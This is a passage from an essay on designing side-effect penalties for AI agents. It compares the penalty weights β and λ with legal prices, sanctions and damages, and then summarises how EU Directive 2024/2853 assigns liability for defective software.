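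A limit also addresses the complaint that a price lets anyone who can pay do harm, since no reward, however large, makes the reckless plan permissible. Courts can similarly issue an injunction, an order that forbids future violations. Yelderman notes that a judge deciding whether to grant one is often choosing between leaving the defendant to pay damages and threatening him with punishment for contempt of court.

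An agent cannot work if it may take no risk of irreparable harm, because every car journey carries some risk of death, so the designer has to choose a tolerable probability. A sensible design would limit the probability of irreparable harm and penalize lesser harms such as broken vases and spilled coffee, with someone answerable for deciding which harms belong in each category.

### What β expresses

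Ordinary damages leave little room to choose a multiplier, because the aim is to repay the claimant's loss once. No comparable aim fixes the value of β. Lindner and colleagues point out that β may have to convert units, for example from lost states into points of reward. They also quote a suggestion by Turner and others that β loosely expresses how much the designer suspects the reward is wrong. A designer who had described the task perfectly, including all its side effects, would need no penalty, and the less a designer trusted the description, the higher they would set β.

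Neither account settles how much harm a benefit is worth. Multiplying Alice's investment by 20 raises her average return from $100 to $2,000, but on the figures given it causes about $158 of expected harm, because her losses grow too. The certain trade brings in $110 with no harm. A harm-averse assistant multiplies the investment if λ, the weight it gives to harm, is below about 12, and makes the trade if λ is above that. Whether λ should be 10 or 15 depends on how Alice feels about losses that her assistant causes, not on any fact about the stock market.

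So Alice should choose it if she is the only person at risk. This is harder when the agent's owner collects the reward and other people suffer the harm, because the owner has a reason to set β low. Richens and colleagues think a fairly large λ suits medicine, where people expect treatments to do far more good than harm, but that is a convention of one profession.

Cooter's distinction between prices and sanctions suggests a way to make the exact size of a penalty matter less. People do too much harm if a price is half what it should be, but most still obey a sanction that is half what it should be, provided it exceeds what they would gain by crossing the line. A designer who is confident about where the line is can therefore add a large fixed penalty for crossing it and worry less about the exact figure. The penalty then no longer rises smoothly from zero at the line, as it did in Kahan's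 account, so a designer who draws the line in the wrong place will get an agent that is needlessly timid or needlessly harmful.

### Who pays for damage by software

The points an agent loses do not compensate anyone, whatever the value of β. An injured person has to seek compensation from the people or companies behind the agent, and the damages they expect to pay may affect how carefully they design it.

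EU Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products deals with part of this. It replaces a 1985 directive and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software unless it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive's rules into national law, and the rules cover products that reach the market after that date. The directive does not bind English courts.

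A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this may consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, but the manufacturer may rebut the presumption.

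Some of these rules resemble those in the assembled penalty. The safety that people may expect plays much the same role as careful conduct, and a manufacturer owes an injured person no less because a third party also contributed to the damage. The directive also compensates only people, and only for harm to life and health (including medically recognised psychological harm), property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and data not used for professional purposes.

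The directive would therefore help a passenger injured by a defective self-driving car, or a family whose photographs a defective program destroyed. A business whose software agent paid a £500 invoice twice would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other national law, because the directive does not allow claims for purely financial loss alone.
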